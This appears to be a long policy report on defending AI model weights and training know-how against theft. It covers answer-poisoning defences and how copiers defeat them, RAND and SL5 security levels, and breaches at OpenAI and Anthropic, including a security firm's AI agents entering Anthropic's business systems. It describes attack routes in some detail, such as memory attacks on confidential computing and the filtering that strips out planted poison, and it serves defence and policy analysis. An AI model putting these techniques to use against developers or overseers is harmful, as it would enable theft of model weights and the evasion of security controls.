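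A more serious problem is that most of these tests end once the student has trained on the answers. A capable copier would then train the student further on problems with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added this step. It tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

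After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers poisoned at the two lower strengths did almost as well as one trained on normal answers. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the poisoned answers still helped the copier. Only the highest strength did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial product.

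The proposed explanation is that a teacher's answers widen the range of problems a student can solve when given many attempts, and practice then makes it solve them reliably. The student in this test had only half a billion parameters, and the problems were all mathematical. The effects of poisoning might last longer in subjects such as legal advice, where software can't easily check which of the student's attempts were right.

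### False entries in a stolen database

A thief may also take a database that a model consults. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called AURA for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items, such as a film and its year of release. AURA adds plausible false facts that the owner can remove but a thief can't.

It first looks for the smallest set of items that touches every link in the graph, so that a few false facts can affect as many questions as possible. For each of these items, it generates false links and fake items that copy all of the real item's links. It then tests how much each would change a model's answers, and plants the most damaging one. Every entry, true or false, gets an encrypted tag. The owner's software decrypts the tags with a secret key and discards the false entries before they reach the model. The encryption has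 to produce a different code each time, or a thief could sort the entries into two groups without the key.

In tests with four databases and four models, the thief's system gave wrong answers to 94–96% of the questions it had answered correctly with the clean database. Authorised users received the same answers as before and waited 1–14% longer. The best cleaning method removed about 20% of the false entries from one database, and the thief's system still got 82.3% of those questions wrong. That method had learnt from the clean database, which a real thief wouldn't have.

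AURA does honest users so little harm because the owner can filter out the false entries before using the data. A chatbot's owner can't filter its answers this way, because the customer and the copier receive the same text.

The defence depends on keeping the key secret. The service needs the key to answer every question, so an intruder who controls the server might find it. An insider who is allowed to use the service gets clean answers and could slowly rebuild the database from them, although Wang and colleagues expect monitoring to detect so many queries. They also argue that a thief with enough experts to check the database could have built one instead. This seems too optimistic, because checking a fact is often easier than discovering it, and a thief could limit the checks to the facts that matter most to them.

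A developer could perhaps protect stored training examples in the same way and filter them just before a training run, but Wang and colleagues tested only knowledge graphs.

### Canary traps

A canary trap gives each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy points to the person or team it came from. Ten places with two possible wordings each give 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest making these small changes to training recipes, settings or internal documentation. They include canary traps in the fourth of RAND's five security levels for know-how, a level that should stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. RAND based these levels on expert judgement and published literature, not on trials of canary traps.

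A change to the content can survive copying that removes a file's labels. Linwei Ding's copies lacked the file details that Google's monitoring looked for, but a canary such as an altered number in a chip specification would have survived. It wouldn't have exposed him early, because Google would first have had to see one of his copies. Forensic watermarks in stolen weights have the same limitation.

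A canary could also spoil the thief's work if the altered detail mattered, for example a setting that made a training run fail. But it would also spoil the work of a colleague who trusted the document. A company can avoid this by altering only details that don't affect the result. The canary then helps to find the leaker but doesn't reduce the value of what they took. Two readers who compare their copies will also notice the differences.

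### How copiers can respond

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". This is plausible because any careful developer checks its training data. A filter for correctness and readability, like the one DeepSeek used on R1's solutions, would probably reject the answer about the painter, even though its result was right.

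Copiers can also put the same question to several companies' models and discard answers that disagree, since two developers are unlikely to plant the same error. Training on several models' answers also dilutes any one developer's poison. A backdoor might survive dilution, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant one. But a developer that planted a backdoor could harm people who later used the copier's model and had no part in the copying.

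Filtering does make copying more expensive. If poisoning forced a copier to throw away half of its answers, each useful one would cost twice as much. At the prices assumed earlier for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the bill for output would rise from about $7.5 million to $15 million, plus the cost of checking the answers. That would hurt a small company but probably not deter a large one.

### What honest customers lose

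Developers can limit the harm to customers by altering answers only for suspected copiers. The agencies recommend this, and CyberInsider reports that their advice applies when the provider is highly confident that a user is copying. But copiers can be hard to tell from other customers. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Poisoning every answer sent to that network would also have affected those customers.

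Even a good detector can flag more honest accounts than copiers' accounts if copiers are rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts in a million belong to copiers, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 copiers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Javaheri and colleagues favour judging groups of related requests together, which might reduce such mistakes.

Secretly altering answers has an advantage over a ban because a copier who doesn't notice has no reason to switch accounts. But the secrecy also makes mistakes worse for honest customers, who can appeal a closed account but may rely on subtly worse code or medical information. A provider should therefore require much stronger evidence for this defence than for a ban, and avoid altering facts or working code.

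### Evidence that would settle the question

In the most useful laboratory test, an independent team would train a student model on a large model's altered answers, using every normal step, including filtering, other teachers and reinforcement learning. The team would train a second student on the same number of unaltered answers, and the defence would have to leave the first student clearly weaker than the second. Ordinary users would also need to compare the altered and unaltered answers without knowing which was which.

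Fake tools could provide evidence from real cases of copying. Anthropic could invent a name for a decoy tool and lodge it with an outside body before using it. If a rival's open-weight model later called that tool without prompting, anyone with the weights could confirm it. Such a call would be strong evidence that Claude's answers had reached the rival's training data, though the decoy would have harmed the model only if such calls made it fail at real tasks. For canary traps, the equivalent would be a documented case in which an altered detail identified a leaker and separate evidence, such as access logs, confirmed it.

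## Security levels for weights and know-how: RAND's frameworks and the SL5 standard

No developer can afford to defend against every attacker, so each has to decide which ones to keep out. RAND's 2024 framework for weights sorts attackers into five grades and lists the measures that should stop each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to know-how in 2026. That year, a separate group began turning the highest security level, SL5, into a standard that companies could build to.

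### Five grades of attacker

The grades, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), describe single operations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
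| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | A criminal gang, an industrial spy or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | A routine operation by a leading state-backed group |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public research | Years | $1 billion | One of a powerful state's few top priorities |

Linwei Ding, an insider, would count as OC3. Insiders have far less money than a criminal gang but already have access, and RAND judged that stopping either takes a similar investment. The budgets for OC4 and OC5 understate what a state can do, because its operations also use infrastructure built for other purposes and powers such as intercepting communications. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

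RAND then listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and getting around that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as model extraction), eavesdropping and other indirect access to data, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Most of the 38 have happened somewhere. Some are very cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a computer.

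For each attack, experts scored each grade of attacker from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation was to succeed, usually against an average technology company with basic security. A defence generally belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attacks seemed out of reach for OC3 and below but feasible for a state. A company that plans only for criminals will probably have no defence against those eight.

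A thief needs only one route that works. If a developer guards its main servers perfectly but leaves a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, the thief can take that copy. Extra spending on software security can't make up for poor physical security.

### What each level adds for weights

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, are cumulative, and each should stop attackers in the category with the same number. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as logins that require more than a password, regular software updates and a record of who opens sensitive files. At this level, RAND advises companies to buy established security products, because building their own is more likely to create vulnerabilities than to fix them.

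SL2 applies basic security measures throughout the company and adds protections for the weights. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy on its network. Staff use physical security keys for sensitive access, and outsiders review the defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

A developer at SL3 assumes that an attacker may already be inside. It cuts the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and researchers use the model through an interface designed to prevent copying. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team is given the system's design and code and tries to break in, and staff search the data centre for unauthorised devices. Two independent layers of security protect the weights in case one fails.

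The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this limit was unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface makes the disagreement less important, because it lets most researchers work without being able to copy the weights.

At SL4, the developer stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit on isolated machines, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Specialised equipment handles every outside connection. The developer vets its investors and hires people who have dealt with state attackers and can find unreported flaws. It needs four independent layers of security, since a state may know of many such flaws at once.

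Under SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, with protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most secret intelligence. Everyone who enters is supervised. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and uses eight independent layers of security. Engineers may not connect an outside device to find a fault, even during a serious breakdown.

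The isolation rule exempts copies in production use, so the most exposed copies get less protection. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that serving a model to users at that level would require more research. It recommended developing sealed hardware that holds the weights and offers only a narrow interface for running them.

### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects a file in storage or in transit. But a processor needs unencrypted weights to run a model, so the server decrypts them into memory, where an intruder who controls the operating system can read them. Confidential computing, introduced at SL4, keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the protected hardware that uses them.

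When the chip starts, it measures the software it is running and signs the result with a secret key built in at the factory. The owner of the weights checks this signed statement, called an attestation, and releases the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the software is approved. The chip then decrypts the weights in an area that the operating system can't read, and encrypts data again before sending it out.

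RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that even with confidential computing, an intruder might combine individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. A chip could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, but current commercial chips can't do that.

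Physical access is a more immediate problem. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that used devices attached to a server's memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to bypass protections in Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment and recovered secret keys, in some cases including those used for attestation. With an attestation key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the owner might then send it the key to the weights.

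The makers of commercial systems don't claim to stop physical attacks like these, but the attacks still matter for AI chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so an attack on that processor could expose a model running on the AI chip. Confidential computing is therefore most useful against people who break in over the network. A developer still needs guards, locked racks and tamper detection against anyone who can touch the servers, including the staff of any cloud company it rents them from.

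### Why know-how needs its own levels

Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a developer can't lock it up on a few servers as it can weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack on it. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are new. One is planting poisoned data that makes a model leak secrets. The other five rely on watching or talking to people: recruiting former employees, drawing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Seeing a whiteboard could be enough to reveal a training method, though it wouldn't help someone steal a terabyte of weights.

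The experts thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and compromised software packages, because these attacks depend mainly on the victim's mistakes. They worried most about human intelligence, including secrets that staff accidentally reveal at conferences or parties.

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add further measures to those that protect weights. The main addition is compartmentalisation, which divides information so that no one person or system holds all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a fictional company that has a secret recipe for training models cheaply. Dr Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

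| Level | How the company divides information | What happens to Dr Chen's request |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers informally limit sensitive work to people who need it | The other team's leader gives her a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments have code names, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | A cleared colleague writes a summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these teams |
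| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | Two people must approve the transfer, her copy carries a hidden mark, and her computer tracks any document she makes from it |
| ISL5 | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an office that can't see the technical content passes on her request, and the summary arrives on a storage device under the control of two people |

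At ISL1, a thief with one employee's password could read the recipe. At ISL4, a thief who controlled every server Dr Chen's team used would get only the summary. At ISL5, the thief would need a separate operation, using spies or physical entry, for each compartment.

The example works because Dr Chen needs only a summary, but in real research, an engineer trying to find out why a training run failed may need the details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several fields, which makes the ban on working in more than one top compartment particularly difficult. Senior managers would also need to know a lot about several compartments to decide what to train next, so they would remain valuable targets.

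The other measures become stricter at each level. ISL3 bans personal devices and removable storage from research work, adds background checks and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. ISL4 limits travel and allows remote work only from approved fixed locations. It requires shielded systems and soundproof rooms, and it bans AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. ISL5 bans remote work on secret methods, restricts certain insights to people with one country's security clearance, and might require some staff to live on site.

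### The evidence and the disputes

Twenty experts contributed to the 2026 framework, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by filling in worksheets separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts. Participants judged whether attackers of each grade could carry out each attack and whether the proposed defences would stop them. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted the measures.

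This is a reasonable way to draw up a first list, but it doesn't show that the measures work, because nobody tested them at a real company. The group had eight specialists in security engineering or leadership but only one in AI research, so it was better placed to judge the threats than how much the measures would hinder research. The report cites an appendix for the full feasibility scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation instead, so outsiders can't check how closely the experts agreed. The 2024 framework has a broader base, with 32 interviews and a published table of scores, though it also relies on judgement.

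In both studies, the experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. For know-how, some experts from conventional computer security questioned whether physical measures such as shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The attacks on confidential computing support the intelligence experts' view for servers, because they show how little equipment a thief needs after getting in, but they aren't evidence about whether research offices need soundproofing.

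The experts also argued about whether protecting the secrets was worth the disruption that the highest security levels would cause to research. Both sides generally accepted that these levels would be very disruptive and that they were needed to stop a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the decision to each company and don't estimate how much the measures would slow research. The answer probably depends on how long a secret stays valuable, because years of construction can't be justified to protect a method that rivals will discover within weeks.

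The 2024 experts also disagreed about RAND's limit on outgoing data. Some called it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal use, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Later work on compressing weights and answers, covered earlier, suggests that the limit's effect depends heavily on how much data the model has to send out.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the first draft of its standard a year later. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

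The draft adapts its 43 controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which is also developing its own controls for AI from the same catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and vetted staff, and leave the rest for later versions.

The draft SL5 standard is written for a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Much of the value of such a model comes from its use inside the company, so it doesn't have to answer customers over the internet. The draft can therefore forbid all outside network connections, a rule few commercial services could accept.

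The company's isolated network may cover several sites, but the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave. AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices. Like other limits on outgoing data, this one works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send.

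The buildings follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have interlocking doors and shielding against electronic emissions. Wireless devices are forbidden, and windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. The AI chips must block the rest of the server from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to one another and detect tampering. Developers need to ask for these features early, because manufacturers can't add them after finishing the design.

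Thiergart and colleagues identify several unresolved problems in their draft. A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so its vetting may be too weak to catch a foreign agent. The draft requires companies to screen all outside data for poisoned material, although no current method is reliable against a skilled attacker. Training one model across several sites might become impractical if the updates have to travel by courier. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and they ask whether this provides real assurance. An independent inspector would be more convincing, particularly if the company is in a hurry to start using the site.

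### A national programme, and doubts that any defence would hold

Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND frameworks, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies are unlikely to build all this on their own, because a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't.

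Nevo therefore proposes a two- to three-year programme led by the White House. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to harden software and prove that it is free of certain flaws. Other agencies would help vet staff and map suppliers. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large ones. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners.

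Nevo expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so much of the spending on Nevo's sites might be for chips and power that developers would buy anyway. The proposal doesn't give the extra cost of security separately.

Even then, the defence might not hold. RAND's experts ranged from thinking that SL3 could stop every attacker to thinking that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Past breaches of American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme give the pessimistic view some support. A model in active use is especially hard to protect because a chip has to decrypt the weights, technicians have to maintain the machines, and a state can try to corrupt any of the people or suppliers involved.

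But the size of the weights still helps the defender, so an isolated model with few users and a strict hardware cap has a fair chance of surviving a network attack, even by a state. It is less safe from an insider who carries a storage device out or a supplier who alters the chips. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. According to Nevo, no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against such an operation, so nobody has been able to test the claim.

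### Choosing levels for one developer

A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that combines level 4 for weights with level 2 for insights. A developer that fears a state will steal its weights but expects only criminals to go after its know-how needs ISL3 for the know-how, because that is the level meant to stop organised criminals. ISL3 also covers insiders.

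For the weights, the choice is between SL4 and SL5. If the model is similar to several rivals' models, stealing it probably won't be one of a state's few top priorities, so SL4 is the sensible target. The developer also sells access to the model over the internet, which isn't yet possible at SL5.

| Area | What the developer must build or change |
|---|---|
| Data centre | Isolated machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips with confidential computing, more guards, and a ban on personal devices nearby |
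| Access to the weights | An interface that prevents copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and direct access for very few |
| Security team | People with experience of state attackers, who regularly try to steal the weights themselves |
| Know-how | Named compartments with access lists, monitored transfers between them, and software that blocks leaks |
| Research offices | Company devices only, no removable storage, clear desks, and screens that outsiders can't see through the windows |
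| Staff | Background checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a proper departure procedure |

The data centre and the chips should come first because they take longest. While it waits for them, the developer can restrict sensitive documents to the people who need them. It should base the limit on outgoing data on the size of a compressed copy of the model, not the full file, and add tamper detection to the servers because of the 2025 attacks. It can do without soundproof rooms, travel restrictions and separate encryption keys for each compartment, so most researchers can work much as they do now.

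This plan has a weakness. Stealing the weights is far cheaper than training a similar model, since an OC4 operation costs up to $10 million and OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million. But if the weights are well guarded, a state with enough chips and engineers could steal the training recipe instead and train its own model. The developer should therefore raise a small group of secrets to ISL4. These are the design of the defences around the weights, which would help any state trying to break in, and, if the developer fears a state that could use them, its most valuable training methods.

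## Two break-ins, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the controls around the weights

Two break-ins give a rough idea of how developers' actual defences compared with the ones RAND's levels say they ought to have. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI, and in October 2026 a security start-up announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. As far as is publicly known, neither intruder reached model weights, but both reached staff discussions.

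### The OpenAI forum, 2023

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report, cites two people familiar with the incident who said the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker is not thought to have obtained any training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

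These accounts agree only if "algorithms" is read narrowly. The newspaper's sources said the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, and a design detail can be a valuable insight even without code. Nobody has published the posts, so outsiders can't tell whether they explained a new training method or only mentioned one.

The timing suggests that the stolen details could have been valuable. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its size, architecture and training method secret. A rival with its own chips and engineers could have used such details to skip some experiments. But they would have lost value quickly. In July 2024, the month the public learnt of the theft, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version did about as well as GPT-4 on many tests.

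OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. They knew of nothing that linked the hacker to a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. OpenAI later said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", but didn't describe it (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

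The reason for not telling the FBI is weak. A company can easily misidentify an intruder, and a private hacker can sell what they took to a government. The FBI might also have recognised the intruder's methods from other cases. If a private individual could get into the forum, a foreign intelligence agency probably could too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, made a similar argument to the board after the break-in. He wrote that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the stated reason was a leak of other information but the real motive was political. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation".

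OpenAI later adopted some of the protections the forum had lacked. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff on one secret project had to check that colleagues belonged to it before discussing it in shared offices. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

### Anthropic's business systems, 2026

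Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026. Its researchers tested Anthropic's defences under the company's programme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. They directed AI agents to look for ways in, and the agents found them in third-party software for sales, human resources, IT and administration.

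The table shows what each company has said, based on Yildirim (2026), *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, and Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Less than 12 hours | The researchers had already spent several days trying to break into its own software, without success |
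| What did the agents reach? | Pay, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, with business contacts and basic account records |
| What did they not reach? | No claim to have reached the weights | Users' conversations, source code and weights |
| Who noticed? | Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic | Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before the report, and it cut off access the same day |
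| Did Cathedral follow the rules? | It kept its access to data to a minimum | It did not disclose all of its testing |
| How serious was it? | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

The two accounts differ mainly on how serious the break-in was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic's list of things the agents did not reach leaves out staff messages and transcripts, so it doesn't contradict Cathedral's most worrying claim. The figures of 12 hours and several days can both be right because they refer to different attempts. Together they suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than the products it bought.

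Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to present the facts selectively. Cathedral sells security, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs to reassure its customers. Cathedral's report was still a draft when the news broke, and Chowdhary notes that nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws, which makes it hard for outsiders to check either account.

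The break-in provides little evidence about whether the agents could have reached the weights. If Cathedral's researchers really did keep their access to a minimum, they stopped before a thief would have. A thief would have searched the messages and IT systems for a way further in, and might have found one or been blocked.

Anthropic's monitoring worked better than Google's had in Linwei Ding's case, where the uploads sat in the logs for 19 months. But the agents had already reached the data when Anthropic cut them off, and copying text takes very little time. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence of anyone other than Cathedral using the flaws, which is reassuring only if its records would have shown an earlier intruder.

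### What staff discussions could add to a copy

Neither intruder took anything that would run. A company that already trains models might benefit most from messages about failed experiments, which it could avoid repeating.

Meeting transcripts could be worth more to a thief than chat messages, because people often explain the reasons for a decision aloud. Transcription software turns these conversations into files, and a thief can search thousands of them. The recorder that prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid in a conference room could have captured only what people said there over a few days.

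Salaries and job offers contain no technical information, but they could help a competitor hire the people who have it, or help an intelligence agency choose whom to approach. Customers' contact details are useful for fraud but wouldn't help anyone rebuild a model.

Staff also put confidential material into chatbots. Yildirim mentions another recent "ethical hack", which exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. If those employees used ChatGPT to debug research code, their saved conversations might have contained parts of that code.

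IT systems could be the most dangerous of these to lose, because companies use them to create accounts, reset passwords and manage laptops. An intruder who controlled them might be able to pose as an engineer with access to the weights. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has said that the agents gained such control. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Washington Post that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone, Crónica Viva reports.

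### Separating the office from the weights

A company's office systems have to connect to the outside world, so it has to assume that someone will eventually break into them. The weights therefore need separate protection. Anthropic published its measures in May 2025, when it activated the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Less than a year earlier, its president, Daniela Amodei, had told the New York Times that Anthropic's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands.

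The Anthropic report on ASL-3 lists four main security improvements: limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, control of the software on staff computers, and rules for changing systems.

**Limits on outgoing data** take advantage of the large size of the weights, and security systems can block traffic when it rises unusually. In 2025, Anthropic didn't claim that its limits were strict enough yet. It expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company. A side benefit of the work was that staff had to find out where all the outgoing data was going.

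A limit of this kind does almost nothing to protect conversations. Suppose 2,000 employees each write 50 messages of 200 bytes a day. In a year of 250 working days, they produce 5 gigabytes of text. Copying it at 10 megabits a second would take a little over an hour, compared with 18.5 days for the uncompressed weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters. Even a copy of that model compressed to one bit per parameter would take more than a day.

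**Approval by two people** means that no employee can get access to the weights alone. A thief who steals one engineer's login must also deceive or compromise a second person. The measure works only if the second person understands the request and feels free to refuse it. If engineers approve dozens of requests a day for one another, they will probably stop reading them.

**Control of staff software** means a work computer runs only programs the company has approved. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it shouldn't start. This protects the laptops engineers use to access the weights, but it wouldn't have protected records Anthropic kept in another company's flawed software.

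**Rules for changing systems** require someone to review each change before it takes effect. Without them, an intruder who could edit the software around the weights might gain access by removing the access check. The review can also catch mistakes, such as a new connection that opens a route from the office to the model.

All four depend on keeping the two networks separate. A password that works in the personnel system should not work on the servers that hold the weights, and the people who manage office accounts should not be able to grant access to those servers. If the same administrators manage both networks, a thief who compromises one administrator can get into both. Staff can also weaken the separation by pasting an access key into a chat message.

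### Who the measures were meant to stop

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 measures mainly for attackers who don't work for a state. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy in force at the time, covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It also covers state programmes that attack many targets at once with well-known methods, but excludes states that single out Anthropic, as well as a few private groups with resources similar to those states'. In RAND's terms, this roughly means stopping OC3 attackers but not OC4 attackers.

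The policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3, and it narrowed the requirement on insiders. Earlier versions had covered all employees except those a state had recruited or coerced. The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition is based on access rather than skill.

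Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had argued in 2024 for limits on outgoing data, criticised both the change and its timing. He thought a company should not lower a safety requirement just before declaring that it has met it. Anthropic had presented the change as minor, but Greenblatt pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees it covered. It might cover a large share of the technical staff if it applied to everyone who could work with the weights other than through a restricted interface.

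He also doubted that a company could stop criminal gangs without also defending against these insiders, since gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account. This is his best argument, because a server can't easily tell a dishonest engineer from a criminal using an honest engineer's login, so a defence that fails against one may fail against the other. Greenblatt added that employees can judge security most easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If the policy doesn't require the company to stop them, they have less reason to complain when they find a way.

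Although the change lowered what Anthropic had to guarantee, it may not have removed any actual protection. Two-person approval still restrains an engineer with access, for example. Stopping a determined insider is also very hard, as RAND recognised when it left insiders out of SL2. But RAND did include them in SL3, along with the criminal gangs that Anthropic said it could stop.

Anthropic has since restructured the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments, and the required protections included measures against the theft of weights.

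Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which the company sets out in a safety roadmap and accounts for in risk reports. An appendix now has notes on the safety levels that once organised the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by 8 July, has sections on choosing external reviewers, the access they receive and what their reviews contain.

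Outsiders may learn more from these reports than they did from the old policy, particularly if the reviewers can see how the security works. But Anthropic no longer has to stop if it misses a goal in a roadmap. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise about insiders also has to check which version of the policy was in force at the time.

### Commitments at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Outsiders can look up what each level involves and ask whether Google has done it.

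This makes Google's recommendations clearer than Anthropic's 2025 policy, though not always stricter. For a model that could help with biological weapons, Anthropic aimed to stop organised criminals, whom RAND ranks above the attackers that SL2 should stop. Google offers its levels as recommendations for the industry and argues that one developer's security does much less good if others don't match it. That is true when rivals have equally dangerous models, but it doesn't justify waiting if a developer is ahead.

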